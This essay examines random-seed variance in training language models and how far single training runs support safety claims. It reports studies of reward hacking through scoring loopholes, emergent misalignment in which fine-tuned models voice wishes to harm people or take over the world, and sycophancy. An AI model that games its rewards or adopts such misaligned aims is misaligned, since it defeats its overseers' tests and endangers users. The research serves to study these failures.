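Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) raised these concerns about language models in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They cite a 2021 paper by Agarwal and colleagues, among others, as evidence that reinforcement learning is sensitive to very small changes, including the seed. Their own experiment instead measured how much a finished model's score changes when it answers the same questions again.

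"A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning" reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points across 20 sampling seeds for each of nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The variation was greatest on small mathematics tests such as AIME'24, which has only 30 questions, so a single answer changes the score by 3.3 points.

The upper figure of 15 points is hard to reconcile with a 30-question test. If a model's answers to different questions are independent, the standard deviation of its score cannot exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. A later table in the same paper, based on ten sampling seeds, gives standard deviations between 3.2 and 7.7 points for these nine models on AIME'24. On MATH500, which has 500 questions, none exceeds 1.4 points.

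Even the smaller figures are large enough to produce false gains. The OpenRS developers had reported improvements of 10% to 15% from reinforcement learning. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the three OpenRS models on AIME'24, the models scored 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7, compared with 28.7 for the model they were trained from. Several other claimed gains were also within the range of random variation.

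Some gains held up in the retest. DeepScaleR, trained from the same starting point as OpenRS, scored 37.0 on AIME'24 and did significantly better across the tests. Reinforcement learning also helped base models, which have had no training in following instructions. One method raised the MATH500 score of a 7-billion-parameter base model from 64.3 to 79.4. The retest therefore undermines particular claims, many of them about models that had already learned to reason by imitating a larger one, but it does not show that reinforcement learning has no effect.

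The seeds in this study were sampling seeds, not training seeds. Averaged over ten of them, DeepScaleR's lead of 8.3 points has a standard error of about 2.6 points, which is good evidence that one finished model beats another on these 30 questions. Without retraining, we can't tell what a second model from DeepScaleR's recipe would score, or whether the OpenRS recipe would have produced a better model with a different training seed.

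Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, varied the training seed and the sampling seed separately. In their method, the model writes answers, and a frozen copy given the solution supplies a target for every token. There is no reward, but the model still generates its own training data. With one configuration of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, three training seeds gave scores of 35.2, 34.9 and 36.6. Sampling answers from the first of these models with three seeds gave 35.2, 35.5 and 34.3. The ranges are similar, at 1.7 and 1.3 points. Scoring the retrained models also involves sampling answers, so sampling noise could explain most of the difference between them.

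### Language models trained more than once

Ma and colleagues retrained, with five seeds each, three systems that answer questions using a search engine. Their method, SD-Search, answered 42.8% of questions correctly on average over seven tests, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points between runs. It beat AutoRefine, another reinforcement learning method, by 2.4 points on average and was ahead on every seed.

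The spread was larger on individual tests. The table compares this spread with the largest that test noise could produce if a model's mistakes on different questions are independent. For a test with *n* questions and average accuracy *p*, that limit is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

| Test | Questions | Standard deviation between five SD-Search runs | Limit for test noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 125 | 2.6 points | 4.4 points |
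| NQ | 3,610 | 1.0 points | 0.8 points |
| HotpotQA | 7,405 | 1.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 2Wiki | 12,576 | 1.5 points | 0.4 points |
| PopQA | 14,267 | 0.9 points | 0.4 points |

Test noise could account for the whole spread on Bamboogle, but not on the largest tests, where the runs seem to have produced models of slightly different quality. Runs that scored higher on one of the seven tests also tended to score higher on the others. If the seven scores had varied independently, the standard deviation of their average would have been about 0.5 points instead of 0.8.

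The third system, Thinker, learned by supervised fine-tuning, and its average had a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Ma and colleagues say this is consistent with supervised fine-tuning being the more stable method. But five runs of each system are too few to distinguish 0.7 from 0.8, so their experiment is weak evidence that reinforcement learning varies more.

Other recent studies report similar or smaller spreads. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write programs, with three seeds for each of three reward rules. After 6,000 steps, the standard deviations of the overall score were 0.5 points or less. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they were about 0.7 to 1.0 points.

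*WinDOM* (2026) describes a model that learns where to click on a screen. Its three runs started from the same weights, but the seed determined which 8,000 tasks the model trained on, their order, and the model's random attempts. Even so, the best model's scores differed between runs by at most 0.9 points on each of three tests.

*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) compares two reinforcement learning methods, each run with the same three seeds. The methods' average scores over six mathematics tests had standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.6 points across runs. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the new method was ahead by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points. Those differences have a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, whereas independent runs with the same spreads would have given about 0.8. Matched random numbers can make a comparison more precise, and sharing seeds may have done so here, but three pairs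 are too few to rule out coincidence.

A very small spread between runs can be a coincidence. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) reports an average score of 64.18 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.03 points. That score is the mean of a mathematics average and a general average, whose standard deviations were 0.27 and 0.24. If the two had varied independently, the standard deviation of the overall score would have been about 0.18. It was smaller because, in these three runs, better results on one happened to go with worse results on the other. The competing method had only one run, so its spread is unknown.

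### A gain that held and a result that did not

*Outcome-Routed Distillation and Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (Lu, Zhu and Clark, 2026) reports two training runs of a 26-billion-parameter model that used the same data and differed only in the seed. The aim was to improve the model's tool-calling (choosing the right function and inputs for a request) without making it worse at mathematics. Compared with an earlier version of the model, tool-calling improved by 16.4 points in the first run and 18.2 in the second. Either run alone would have led a researcher to the same conclusion.

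The mathematics result was less stable. The model writes by refining a whole stretch of text in several steps, and the team tested it with different numbers of steps. With 8 steps, the first run scored 1.5 points below the earlier version, which was not a significant difference, but the second scored 4.0 points below, which was. With 24 steps, the first run scored 2.1 points below the earlier version and the second matched it exactly. If the team had stopped after the first run, it could have reported that it had found no significant loss in mathematics.

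This result does not show that skills trained by reward are less repeatable. The recipe trained tool-calling with rewards, but trained mathematics by having the model imitate its earlier version. The tool-calling rewards may still have disturbed mathematics, since both skills depend on the same weights. Test noise could also explain the gaps between the two runs. The largest was 2.5 points, or 15 of the 608 questions, and if the runs' mistakes were independent, such a difference could have a standard deviation of up to 2.8 points.

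### Why recent runs may vary less

One likely reason is the starting model. HalfCheetah's networks began with random weights, so the seed affected both the starting point and the rest of training. The language models began from a shared checkpoint that could already do part of the task, which is like starting with many balls in the urn comparison. *WinDOM* gives some support for this. When its developers skipped the initial supervised training of a 2-billion-parameter model, badly formatted answers dominated the early rewards and accuracy never rose above 30%. That result shows how much the starting point matters to success, but it doesn't measure the effect on variance between runs.

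Starting from a strong model does not guarantee similar results across runs. The three Greek models of Kirouane and Petrocheilos also started from the same strong checkpoint, but their scores differed by as much as 7.7 points after supervised fine-tuning.

Short training may also limit the spread, because early random differences have less time to grow. SD-Search trained for 200 steps, and Lu and colleagues trained each run for 240. But Zheng and colleagues' programming models remained close together after 6,000 steps, so short training cannot be the whole explanation.

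Larger tests reduce measurement noise, as the Bamboogle figures suggest. Test size is a less convincing explanation of the contrast with HalfCheetah, since Henderson's final scores already averaged 100 attempts per run. Selective publication may also contribute, if researchers are more willing to publish repeated runs that agree.

None of these studies distinguishes between the explanations. An experiment could train from a weak and a strong checkpoint, using the same algorithm and many seeds, and measure the spread across seeds at several points during training. This would be expensive, since a single run of the 32-billion-parameter programming model used 256 GPUs for about 44 hours.

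The small spreads also come from at most five runs per recipe, too few to rule out an occasional collapse. Many comparisons use even fewer runs. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) trained most of its configurations once and three twice. It describes its two-seed results as only an indication of the variance.

These figures also do not cover the earlier stages of training. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated only its final stage, from one shared checkpoint, and warns that the resulting spread does not measure the variation of the full procedure. Repeating the supervised stage as well would give each reinforcement learning run a different starting model. In experiments with BERT, repeating the pretraining widened the differences in behaviour, but the reinforcement learning studies here did not repeat it.

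### When models learn to exploit the reward

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied runs in which models learn to exploit a flaw in their reward. They trained models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on programming problems, leaving loopholes that let a model earn a reward without solving the problem. The onset of exploitation is the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts use the loophole. They recorded 325 runs of 33 recipes, using about 9,000 GPU-hours.

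Eight of the recipes were each run ten times with different seeds. Each set of ten was then repeatedly split into two groups of five, much as Henderson and colleagues had done with HalfCheetah. The two groups' median onsets differed by 23.5% on average. If onsets roughly follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is about 39% of the typical onset, and two single runs would differ by about 44% on average. Five runs per recipe were also too few to rank the recipes reliably, since the rankings from the two groups had a correlation of only 0.67.

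Variation of this size can mislead a team that tests a recipe once. Suppose exploitation begins to dominate at step 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 78 steps. A team that trains one model for 150 steps has a 74% chance of stopping before that happens. It might conclude that the recipe is safe for runs of this length, although exploitation would take over in about one run in four.

Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that supports the feedback explanation. For each programming problem, it stores the probabilities that the model will answer correctly, exploit the loophole or do something else. At each step *t*, it draws a batch of attempts *B* from those probabilities *S* and updates them:

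*S*ₜ₊₁ ∝ *α*(*B*ₜ) × *S*ₜ + *β*(*B*ₜ)

The term *α* strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and *β* introduces new ones. Both depend on which attempts the simulator draws at random. This simplifies the actual calculation, which the team fitted to ten runs of the smaller model. Repeated simulations of a recipe start from the same probabilities and differ only in the random draws. Even so, the spread of simulated onsets resembled the real spread for recipes not used to fit the simulator. Chance in the model's attempts, fed back through training, could therefore produce much of the observed variation.

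The recipe also had a large effect. By changing only the order and selection of training problems, Deng and colleagues found recipes that ran 96.6% longer before exploitation took over. Moving from easy problems to hard ones made exploitation worse, and more attempts per problem brought it on sooner. The model's initial rate of exploitation predicted the onset poorly, because some models that exploited the loophole more often at the start took longer to reach the onset.

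Zheng and colleagues studied a milder form of exploitation, in which a program passes small tests but is too slow for large inputs. Their strictest reward required a program to pass every test, while the loosest one they repeated with several seeds ignored tests with inputs of a thousand or more. On 123 hard problems, 17.3% of programs exceeded a time or memory limit after training with the loose reward, compared with 8.7% with the strict one. The standard deviations across three seeds were 1.3 and 0.9 points, much smaller than the difference between the two rewards.

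The type of failure varied more than the overall score. With the strict reward, wrong answers and crashes on the hard problems made up 49.0% of results, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, compared with 0.2 for the overall score. Part of this variation is probably noise from the small number of hard problems. The reward may also contribute, because it gives nothing for either a slow program or a wrong one and so does not directly favour either kind of failure.

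Studies of how to prevent exploitation often use fewer repeated runs. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) tests one such method in a small simulated world, mostly with single runs of at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original study. It reports no exploitation in the runs where a learned model supplied the approval signal, but notes that these agents may have had too little training to succeed at anything, including exploitation.

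## What happens to safety findings when the training is repeated?

When researchers repeat the training, large safety effects usually keep their direction but change in size, while small effects can disappear or reverse. Even so, many safety experiments train only one model per condition. Whether one model is enough depends on what the researchers claim.

### Claims about possibilities, models and recipes

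Safety researchers may claim that something can happen, that a particular model does it, or that a training recipe causes or prevents it. These claims need different evidence.

One training run can show that an effect is possible. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on insecure code. The model then expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world, in answer to questions unrelated to code. Broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task is called emergent misalignment, and a single model that shows it is enough to refute the belief that narrow training can only have narrow effects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) later repeated the experiment.

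Researchers can test a claim about one particular model by collecting many answers from it, without repeating the training. If the model gives no harmful answers to 1,000 test questions, its true rate of harmful answers on questions of that kind is probably below 0.3%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. More harmless answers would lower this limit.

A claim that a recipe causes or prevents a behaviour needs several runs, because it also covers models that nobody has trained yet. Sellam and colleagues, who repeated BERT's pretraining, noted that an experiment on one model supports conclusions about that model but not necessarily about its recipe, which includes the network design, the data, the way of drawing the initial weights and the training objective. A conclusion about a recipe is a single-run claim if it rests on one trained model per arm.

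Testing a model before and after one training run can show that the run made it more harmful, because the checkpoint would not have changed by itself. But the test can't show whether the insecure code was responsible or whether any fine-tuning would have had the same effect. Betley and colleagues therefore also trained models on secure code, and those models did not become misaligned. This comparison isolates the effect of the insecure code only if the two models differ by more than a change of seed could produce.

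### Harmless data and unsafe requests

Fine-tuning can make a model more willing to carry out harmful requests even when the training data are harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested how consistently this finding holds across seeds. They used two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, and two datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, each with 14,624 ordinary instructions and answers. They trained each model on each dataset with five seeds, making five passes through the data and saving a copy after each. They then gave every copy 440 unsafe requests, ten in each of 44 categories such as terrorism, self-harm and fake news. The harmfulness score is the share of requests that the model carried out, as judged by another language model.

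Harmfulness rose substantially in every case, but the size of the increase varied. After four passes through Dolly, Llama's score could be 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.

Some of that gap may come from chance in generating the answers. Suppose all five Llama models would carry out about 78% of such requests in the long run. With 440 requests, chance would give their scores a standard deviation of at most 2 points, and the highest and lowest of five scores would typically be 4 or 5 points apart. A gap of 9 points would occur only about 1% of the time. But the gap Fraser and colleagues described was the widest among 20 combinations of model, dataset and number of passes. If the combinations varied independently, about one such study in five would find a gap that wide even without real differences between seeds. The example is therefore weaker evidence of a seed effect than it seems, although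 it does show how much two valid measurements of the same training procedure can differ.

Smaller effects were less reliable. When Fraser and colleagues averaged over the five seeds, the Llama models were always more harmful at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges for the two temperatures overlapped so much that a researcher who trained only one model could have concluded the opposite. Temperature made no discernible difference for Mistral.

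Fraser and colleagues also used repeated runs to investigate why fine-tuning made the model more harmful. They had Llama write its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions, then fine-tuned it on those answers, again with five seeds. The technical steps were the same, but this training taught the model almost nothing new, and the model ended up much less harmful than after training on the original answers. This supports their conclusion that most of the damage comes from the new content rather than the mechanics of fine-tuning.

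### Emergent misalignment in 12 open models

Schreiber and Goldstein looked for emergent misalignment in 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code, and planned two seeds for every comparison. The trained models completed 240 sentence openings, three times each. One opening was "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A judge model scored each completion from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning fully aligned.

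The effect is the secure model's average score minus the insecure model's, so a positive number means the insecure code did more harm. The table gives the results for six of the models, with *p*-values in parentheses.

| Model | Effect with seed 100 | Effect with seed 200 | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06 (below 0.001) | +4.42 (below 0.001) | Consistent |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.02 (below 0.001) | +1.21 (below 0.001) | Consistent |
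| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 (0.051) | +2.06 (below 0.001) | One seed only |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 (0.205) | +2.29 (0.010) | One seed only |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 (0.192) | +1.00 (below 0.001) | One seed only |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 (0.057) | −0.37 (0.038) | None |

Emergent misalignment was significant with both seeds in two models and with only one of the two seeds in three others. The paper's main text says that six models never showed it, but the accompanying table lists seven. The seventh is Llama-3.1-8B, which has an alignment result for only one seed. An appendix excludes it and counts six models out of 11. Schreiber and Goldstein apparently trained it with both seeds, since they report a truthfulness result for each.

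The experiment found emergent misalignment in five models with seed 200 but in only two with seed 100. A team that used just one seed could easily have gotten the wrong impression of how many models were affected.

### Significant with one seed and not with the other

There is no strong evidence that the two seeds differed in their effect on misalignment for any of the three "one seed only" models. A significant result and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other. The first effect for Llama-3.1-70B, 0.99 with a *p*-value of 0.051, implies a standard error of about 0.51. If the second estimate was equally precise, the difference between the seeds is 1.07 with a standard error of 0.72, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.14. The same calculation gives about 0.07 for Qwen3-30B-Base and, using both of its published *p*-values, about 0.5 for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base.

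The tests may have been too weak to detect the effect both times. Each model completed 240 openings three times, giving 720 answers. With that many answers, the standard error of the difference between two models' average scores cannot exceed 0.26 on a ten-point scale. The standard error for Llama-3.1-70B was 0.51, so at least one of the two models compared must have had fewer than 200 scored answers. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, at least one must have had fewer than 50. This is probably because Schreiber and Goldstein excluded answers that consisted of code. All three are base models, which may well continue a sentence with code after being fine-tuned on it.

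The best evidence of a difference between seeds comes from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which the paper classifies as unaffected. Training on insecure code slightly lowered the model's alignment with one seed and slightly raised it with the other, seed 200. The gap of 0.70 has a *p*-value of about 0.005. Chance would produce a *p*-value that small in at least one of 11 models about 5% of the time, so even this evidence is not conclusive. But a researcher who had run only seed 200 could have reported that insecure code significantly improved the model's alignment.

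Such a report would have been correct about the two models but a poor guide to the training recipe. Each *p*-value in the table is calculated with individual answers as the observations, so it tests whether one insecure model differs from one secure model. It does not account for how much either model would change with a new seed. If each seed counted as one observation, neither of the two consistent models would quite reach significance, because two observations are too few.

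The comparisons are stronger evidence together than individually. Of the 23 with an alignment result, seven were significant in the expected direction, whereas chance alone should produce fewer than one. Larger models were also more affected, with a correlation of 0.67 (*p* = 0.012) between size and average effect across the 12 open models and GPT-4o. Schreiber and Goldstein warn that the two largest effects could account for this correlation. When they fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 became misaligned and the correlation rose to 0.90, though medical training overlaps with test questions about human safety.

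The GPT-4o effect was also in the same direction when repeated, but smaller. Betley and colleagues had classified 20% of the insecure model's answers to eight selected questions as misaligned, and 6% of its answers to a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein found 7.5% on the same eight questions, compared with 0.2% for the model trained on secure code. A difference in judging may explain part of the drop from 20% to 7.5%.

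### Methods of prevention and the second seed

A single training run is weaker evidence that a method prevents harm than that harm can occur. One misaligned model is enough to show that the harm is possible, but a method that produced one well-behaved model could still produce a misaligned one with a different seed.

Schreiber and Goldstein recommend early stopping. The models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned, so a developer could stop training at the last saved copy that showed no significant misalignment. In five of the seven comparisons where emergent misalignment appeared, the model had by that point completed at least 90% of its learning on the coding task.

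The right moment to stop depended on the run. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe copy came at step 24 of 40 with one seed and at step 12 with the other. At those points, the first run had completed 97% of the learning and the second 75%. A developer who used the first run to set a rule of stopping at step 24 would have trained the second run for 12 steps too many. Checking each new run as it trains would avoid this.

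The results for truthfulness varied even more. Schreiber and Goldstein describe two failed runs, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base with seed 200 and Llama-3.1-70B with seed 100, in which the model became less truthful almost as soon as it began to learn the task, so early stopping could not help. According to their table, both models succeeded with the other seed. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had learned the whole task at step 20 without a significant loss of truthfulness, and Llama-3.1-70B had learned 93% of it at step 32. Two runs per model are enough to show that the early loss of truthfulness was not a fixed property of either model, although Schreiber and Goldstein attribute it to the models.

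Another approach is to interfere with the model's internal activity during training. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) gave a 14-billion-parameter model the same answers after two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious. Nadaf used the differences in internal activity to define a small set of directions, called a persona subspace. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%.

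The main interval around the 27.7%, from 21.3% to 34.6%, reflects the choice of test questions. The figure comes from three seeds, and Nadaf's appendix adds the variance between seeds, which most such intervals omit, to the variance between questions. The variance between seeds hardly matters for a drop to zero. The main doubt is about what the method removed, because the treated model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. The method may have destroyed the model's ability to play any bad character.

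Weaker effects in the same study replicated less well. Nadaf fine-tuned the model on insecure code and on the same code presented as teaching material, a change that had largely prevented misalignment in the original experiments. This time, the insecure versions gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and the educational versions 4.5% to 8.0%.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026) used a related method in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. According to Nadaf, misalignment rose from 24% to 51% when they steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona direction during training. They had one seed per arm, which is enough to warn developers that the method can backfire, but not to estimate how often it will.

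Drake and Eberstadt measured how closely the direction learned from insecure code matched the one learned from bad medical advice, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The overlap was 0.27, and resampling the model's answers gave intervals only a few thousandths wide. When they retrained the code model with four other seeds, the overlap ranged from 0.18 to 0.30. They decided not to publish the narrow intervals because these left out the main source of uncertainty.

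Misalignment can also recur across training runs. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to give risky financial advice without making it broadly misaligned. They fine-tuned one 32-billion-parameter model with several learning-rate schedules and looked for a run that was better aligned than another despite having learned the training data at least as well. The largest such advantage kept shrinking as they added test answers, so most of it was measurement noise. No run clearly learned the advice without becoming broadly misaligned, which is more striking because they varied the schedule and not only the seed.

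### Hundreds of runs with scattered effects

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute report one of the largest collections of repeated safety experiments. They fine-tuned seven open models to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied seven kinds of consistency training, which teaches a model to give similar answers across repeated samples or different forms of a question. They used five seeds for models with 7 to 20 billion parameters and one seed for the two models with 70 billion.

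The effects varied so much that their standard deviations often exceeded their averages. Africa and Mani therefore focused on how often consistency training reduced each kind of misbehaviour.

| Misbehaviour | Runs | Share of runs in which it decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 160 | 72% |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 175 | 63% |
| Relying on misleading patterns in the data | 173 | 50% |
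| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user's wrong answer) | 174 | 25% |

These counts add up to 682, but the paper gives a total of 602. The difference may be a counting error, since the paper's breakdown of the total includes 80 runs of two methods, while a later table shows 160 runs for the same two.

A team that did a single run would often have got the direction of the effect wrong. More than a third of the runs did not show the decrease in reward hacking that was typical overall. The seed alone did not cause this variation, because the runs also differed in the model and the kind of consistency training. Some combinations of the two were much more dependable. One method that makes a model's internal activity more consistent reduced reward hacking in all 20 of its runs, by an average of 55 percentage points.

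The study's very small *p*-values should be read with some caution, because the test treats all 160 runs for emergent misalignment as independent. Africa and Mani applied several methods to each misbehaving model, so those runs come from at most 27 models. A model that happened to be easy to correct could count as a success several times.

The study also excluded runs in which the first stage of training failed to produce the intended misbehaviour. This makes sense for studying what happens to misbehaving models, but it means the results don't show how often the first stage works. The exclusion could also slightly exaggerate later improvements, because some models will have qualified partly through luck in the first measurement, though this cannot explain why sycophancy usually increased.

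In the largest models, which had 70 billion parameters, consistency training eliminated emergent misalignment but increased reward hacking, which it had tended to reduce in smaller models. Africa and Mani call these results exploratory. With one seed per model, we can't tell how much of the reversal was due to size and how much to chance.

### One model per condition

Some teams train only one model per condition so that they can test many conditions. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) studied whether developers can instil a motive in a model by training it on documents about that motive before fine-tuning. In the test, the model had a fictional job assigning crews to trading runs, and it could follow a charter of fairness rules or choose the cheapest crew.

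GLM-4.5-Air, a large model, was trained on documents about the charter and then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew led to the same choice. When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 2% of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew lowered that rate to 13%.

Each figure comes from one trained model making 3,000 decisions. If the decisions were independent, the sampling error would be only about 1 point either way. Baines and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly used one seed per condition because repeating the early training would have cost too much. They repeated the last of the three training stages with several seeds for a 12-billion-parameter model, and graph the results. Those runs started from the same earlier checkpoints, so they don't measure how much the results would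 vary if the earlier stages were repeated too.

The comparison models give a rough idea of that variation. They trained on unrelated documents, which should not have favoured either motive. Four of these models had 27 billion parameters and received increasing amounts of such text, followed by the same kind of fine-tuning. They followed the charter in 40%, 32%, 26% and 43% of conflicts. These rates show no steady trend, and their standard deviation is about 8 points, compared with less than 1 point for sampling error. If the amount of unrelated text made no difference, nearly all of this spread came from chance in training.

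By that standard, the fall from 90% to 13% is far too large to be due to the random seed. The rate also fell in other models, from 75% to 5% in one with 27 billion parameters and from 65% to 9% in one with 12 billion.

Baines and colleagues tested whether training on documents helped models follow two charter rules that the later examples never demonstrated. Compliance rose from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in the 27-billion-parameter model. If single runs have a standard deviation of 8 points on this test as well, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the smaller gain, also 11 points, could easily be chance.

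Cost also kept Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) from retraining every model with several seeds in *SHARD*, which aims to make models answer sensitive questions more helpfully without becoming less safe. In their method, a model rewrites a question to bring out a legitimate need, writes a better answer, and then learns from its own improved answers. In one check, they resampled answers from a model they had already trained, but they say this does not replace retraining.

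Manoranjan and colleagues have evidence from more than one run. They tried the method on seven models from four families, and most families became more helpful. Success in several different models is evidence that the method works in general, but much weaker evidence about any one of them. If the method fails in one model, a single run is not enough to tell whether that model is unsuitable or the run was unlucky.

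### Choosing between similar tools

Seed effects cause the most trouble when researchers compare methods that are nearly equally good. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) studied this problem in sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a language model's internal activity into parts in the hope that people can interpret each one. A sparse autoencoder must itself be trained, so its quality can depend on the seed.

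Chanin trained four versions of one autoencoder design with three seeds each and scored them on 34 measures. Only seven measures clearly distinguished differences between the versions from chance variation. On nine others, a different version scored best with each seed. If the best version depended on chance alone, this would happen 38% of the time, so an uninformative measure would often produce this result, though a weakly informative one could too.

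Chanin also scored a single trained autoencoder five times, with different random choices in the test. The standard deviation was 0.2% of the average score on the steadiest measures and 23% on one of the noisiest. Low test noise did not guarantee a clear winner, because scores still varied between training runs.

When Chanin compared autoencoders that differed greatly, the measures' rankings agreed more closely. The average correlation between measures was 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the four similar versions. A researcher who trains each version only once would therefore have a reasonable chance of recognizing a major improvement, but could easily mistake the effect of a lucky seed for a minor improvement.

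### What a system card can support

A system card is a report that an AI developer publishes with a new model, describing what the model can do and how it behaved in safety tests. It usually covers one trained model or a few closely related ones. This is the right evidence for many readers, because everyone who uses the model gets the same weights and doesn't need to know how another training run would have turned out.

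Suppose a card reports 50 harmful answers in 10,000. The 95% confidence interval for that model's harmful-answer rate is roughly 0.4% to 0.7%, as long as real questions resemble the test questions and the released product uses the same instructions and filters. But if the developer trains the next version with the same recipe, its rate could be well outside this interval, because the interval doesn't account for differences between training runs.

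A card may also state that the new model gives half as many harmful answers as the previous one. Testing both models on enough prompts can establish this. If the developer credits a new method of safety training, that is a claim about the training recipe, which is harder to establish because the models probably also differ in size, data and much else, and each comes from a single run.

System cards do not usually report a second full training of the same model, and the cost makes one unlikely. Tests of copies saved at different points in training are not a substitute, because those copies all come from the same run. Independent researchers generally cannot do the second training themselves. Baines and colleagues point out that the data and recipes for this kind of training are not always available, and that their own methods may not match those of the leading companies.

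To save compute, a developer could repeat only the final stages of training, starting from one shared checkpoint. This would measure the variation from those stages but not from earlier ones. The developer could also repeat the whole training process with much smaller models, but the results may not hold for large ones. Schreiber and Goldstein found that training on insecure code consistently caused emergent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Repeating that experiment many times with the smallest models in their study would have shown no sign of the problem.

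## How many runs are enough, and what counts as one observation?

In a comparison of training methods, one run is one observation, no matter how many answers the model gives. The number of runs a team needs depends on how much scores vary between runs and how small a difference the team wants to detect. If the standard deviation between runs is 5 points, reliably detecting a 5-point difference takes about 16 runs per method, and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 99. Few teams have the compute for that many, so they need to know which less compute-intensive designs can replace full repetition.

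### A thousand answers from one model

Ecologists use the term pseudoreplication for counting the wrong thing as an observation. *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) describes a test of whether maple leaves rot at different speeds at different depths of a lake. A researcher fills 16 net bags with leaves, places eight together at one spot 1 metre deep and eight together at one spot 10 metres deep, and finds a significant difference a month later. The test shows that the two spots differ, but not that depth is the reason, because two spots at the same depth might differ just as much. The eight bags at each depth all measure the same spot, so the experiment has only one observation per depth.

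Hurlbert called this error pseudoreplication. Researchers commit it when they test for a treatment effect even though they applied the treatment only once or their repetitions were not independent. He found it in 27% of 176 ecological experiments, and in 48% of those that used statistical tests.

Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, warns computer scientists about the same mistake. A student who simulates a network once and records the delays of a million packets has only one independent observation. Krishnamachari recommends reducing each independent run to one number, such as its average delay, and calculating all statistics from those numbers. In a safety experiment, that number could be each model's rate of harmful answers, since a thousand answers from one model are repeated measurements of a single unit.

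What counts as one observation depends on the claim. For a claim about one finished model, each answer can count as an observation, although answers to the same question tend to resemble one another. Nadaf, who studied how to prevent emergent misalignment, therefore treats the question as the unit. The main result rests on 2,100 answers, 700 from each of three training runs. Each model answered eight standard questions 50 times and 75 others four times, so more than half of the answers concern those eight. This gives 83 observations for a claim about how the models would handle new questions, but only three for a claim about what a new training run would produce.

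### The standard error with one run per arm

Suppose each arm has *S* runs and each model gives *m* answers. Let *σ*ᵣ be the standard deviation of the true failure rate between runs, and *σ*ₐ the standard deviation of a single answer, scored 0 or 100. If the answers from each model are independent, the difference between the arms has this variance:

2 (*σ*ᵣ²/*S* + *σ*ₐ²/(*S* *m*))

The number of answers appears only in the second term, so collecting more of them cannot reduce the first.

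If the failure rate is about 20%, a single answer has a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4, or 40 points. If the failure rate also has a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, then with one run per arm and 1,000 answers from each model, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × (5² + 40²/1,000)), or about 7.3 points. Ignoring the variation between runs would give √(2 × 40²/1,000), or about 1.8 points.

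Suppose the new method's failure rate is 6 points lower than the baseline's. The researcher calculates that this difference is 3.4 standard errors, with a *p*-value of about 0.0008. The correct figure is 0.8 standard errors, with a *p*-value of about 0.4. If the two recipes were equally good, the researcher's test would still be significant 63% of the time.

| Runs per arm | Answers per run | Standard error | A 6-point difference, in standard errors |
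|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 7.3 points | 0.8 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 7.1 points | 0.8 |
| 5 | 200 | 3.6 points | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 3.3 points | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 2.3 points | 2.6 |

Ten times as many answers barely help. Spreading the original 1,000 answers over five models halves the standard error.

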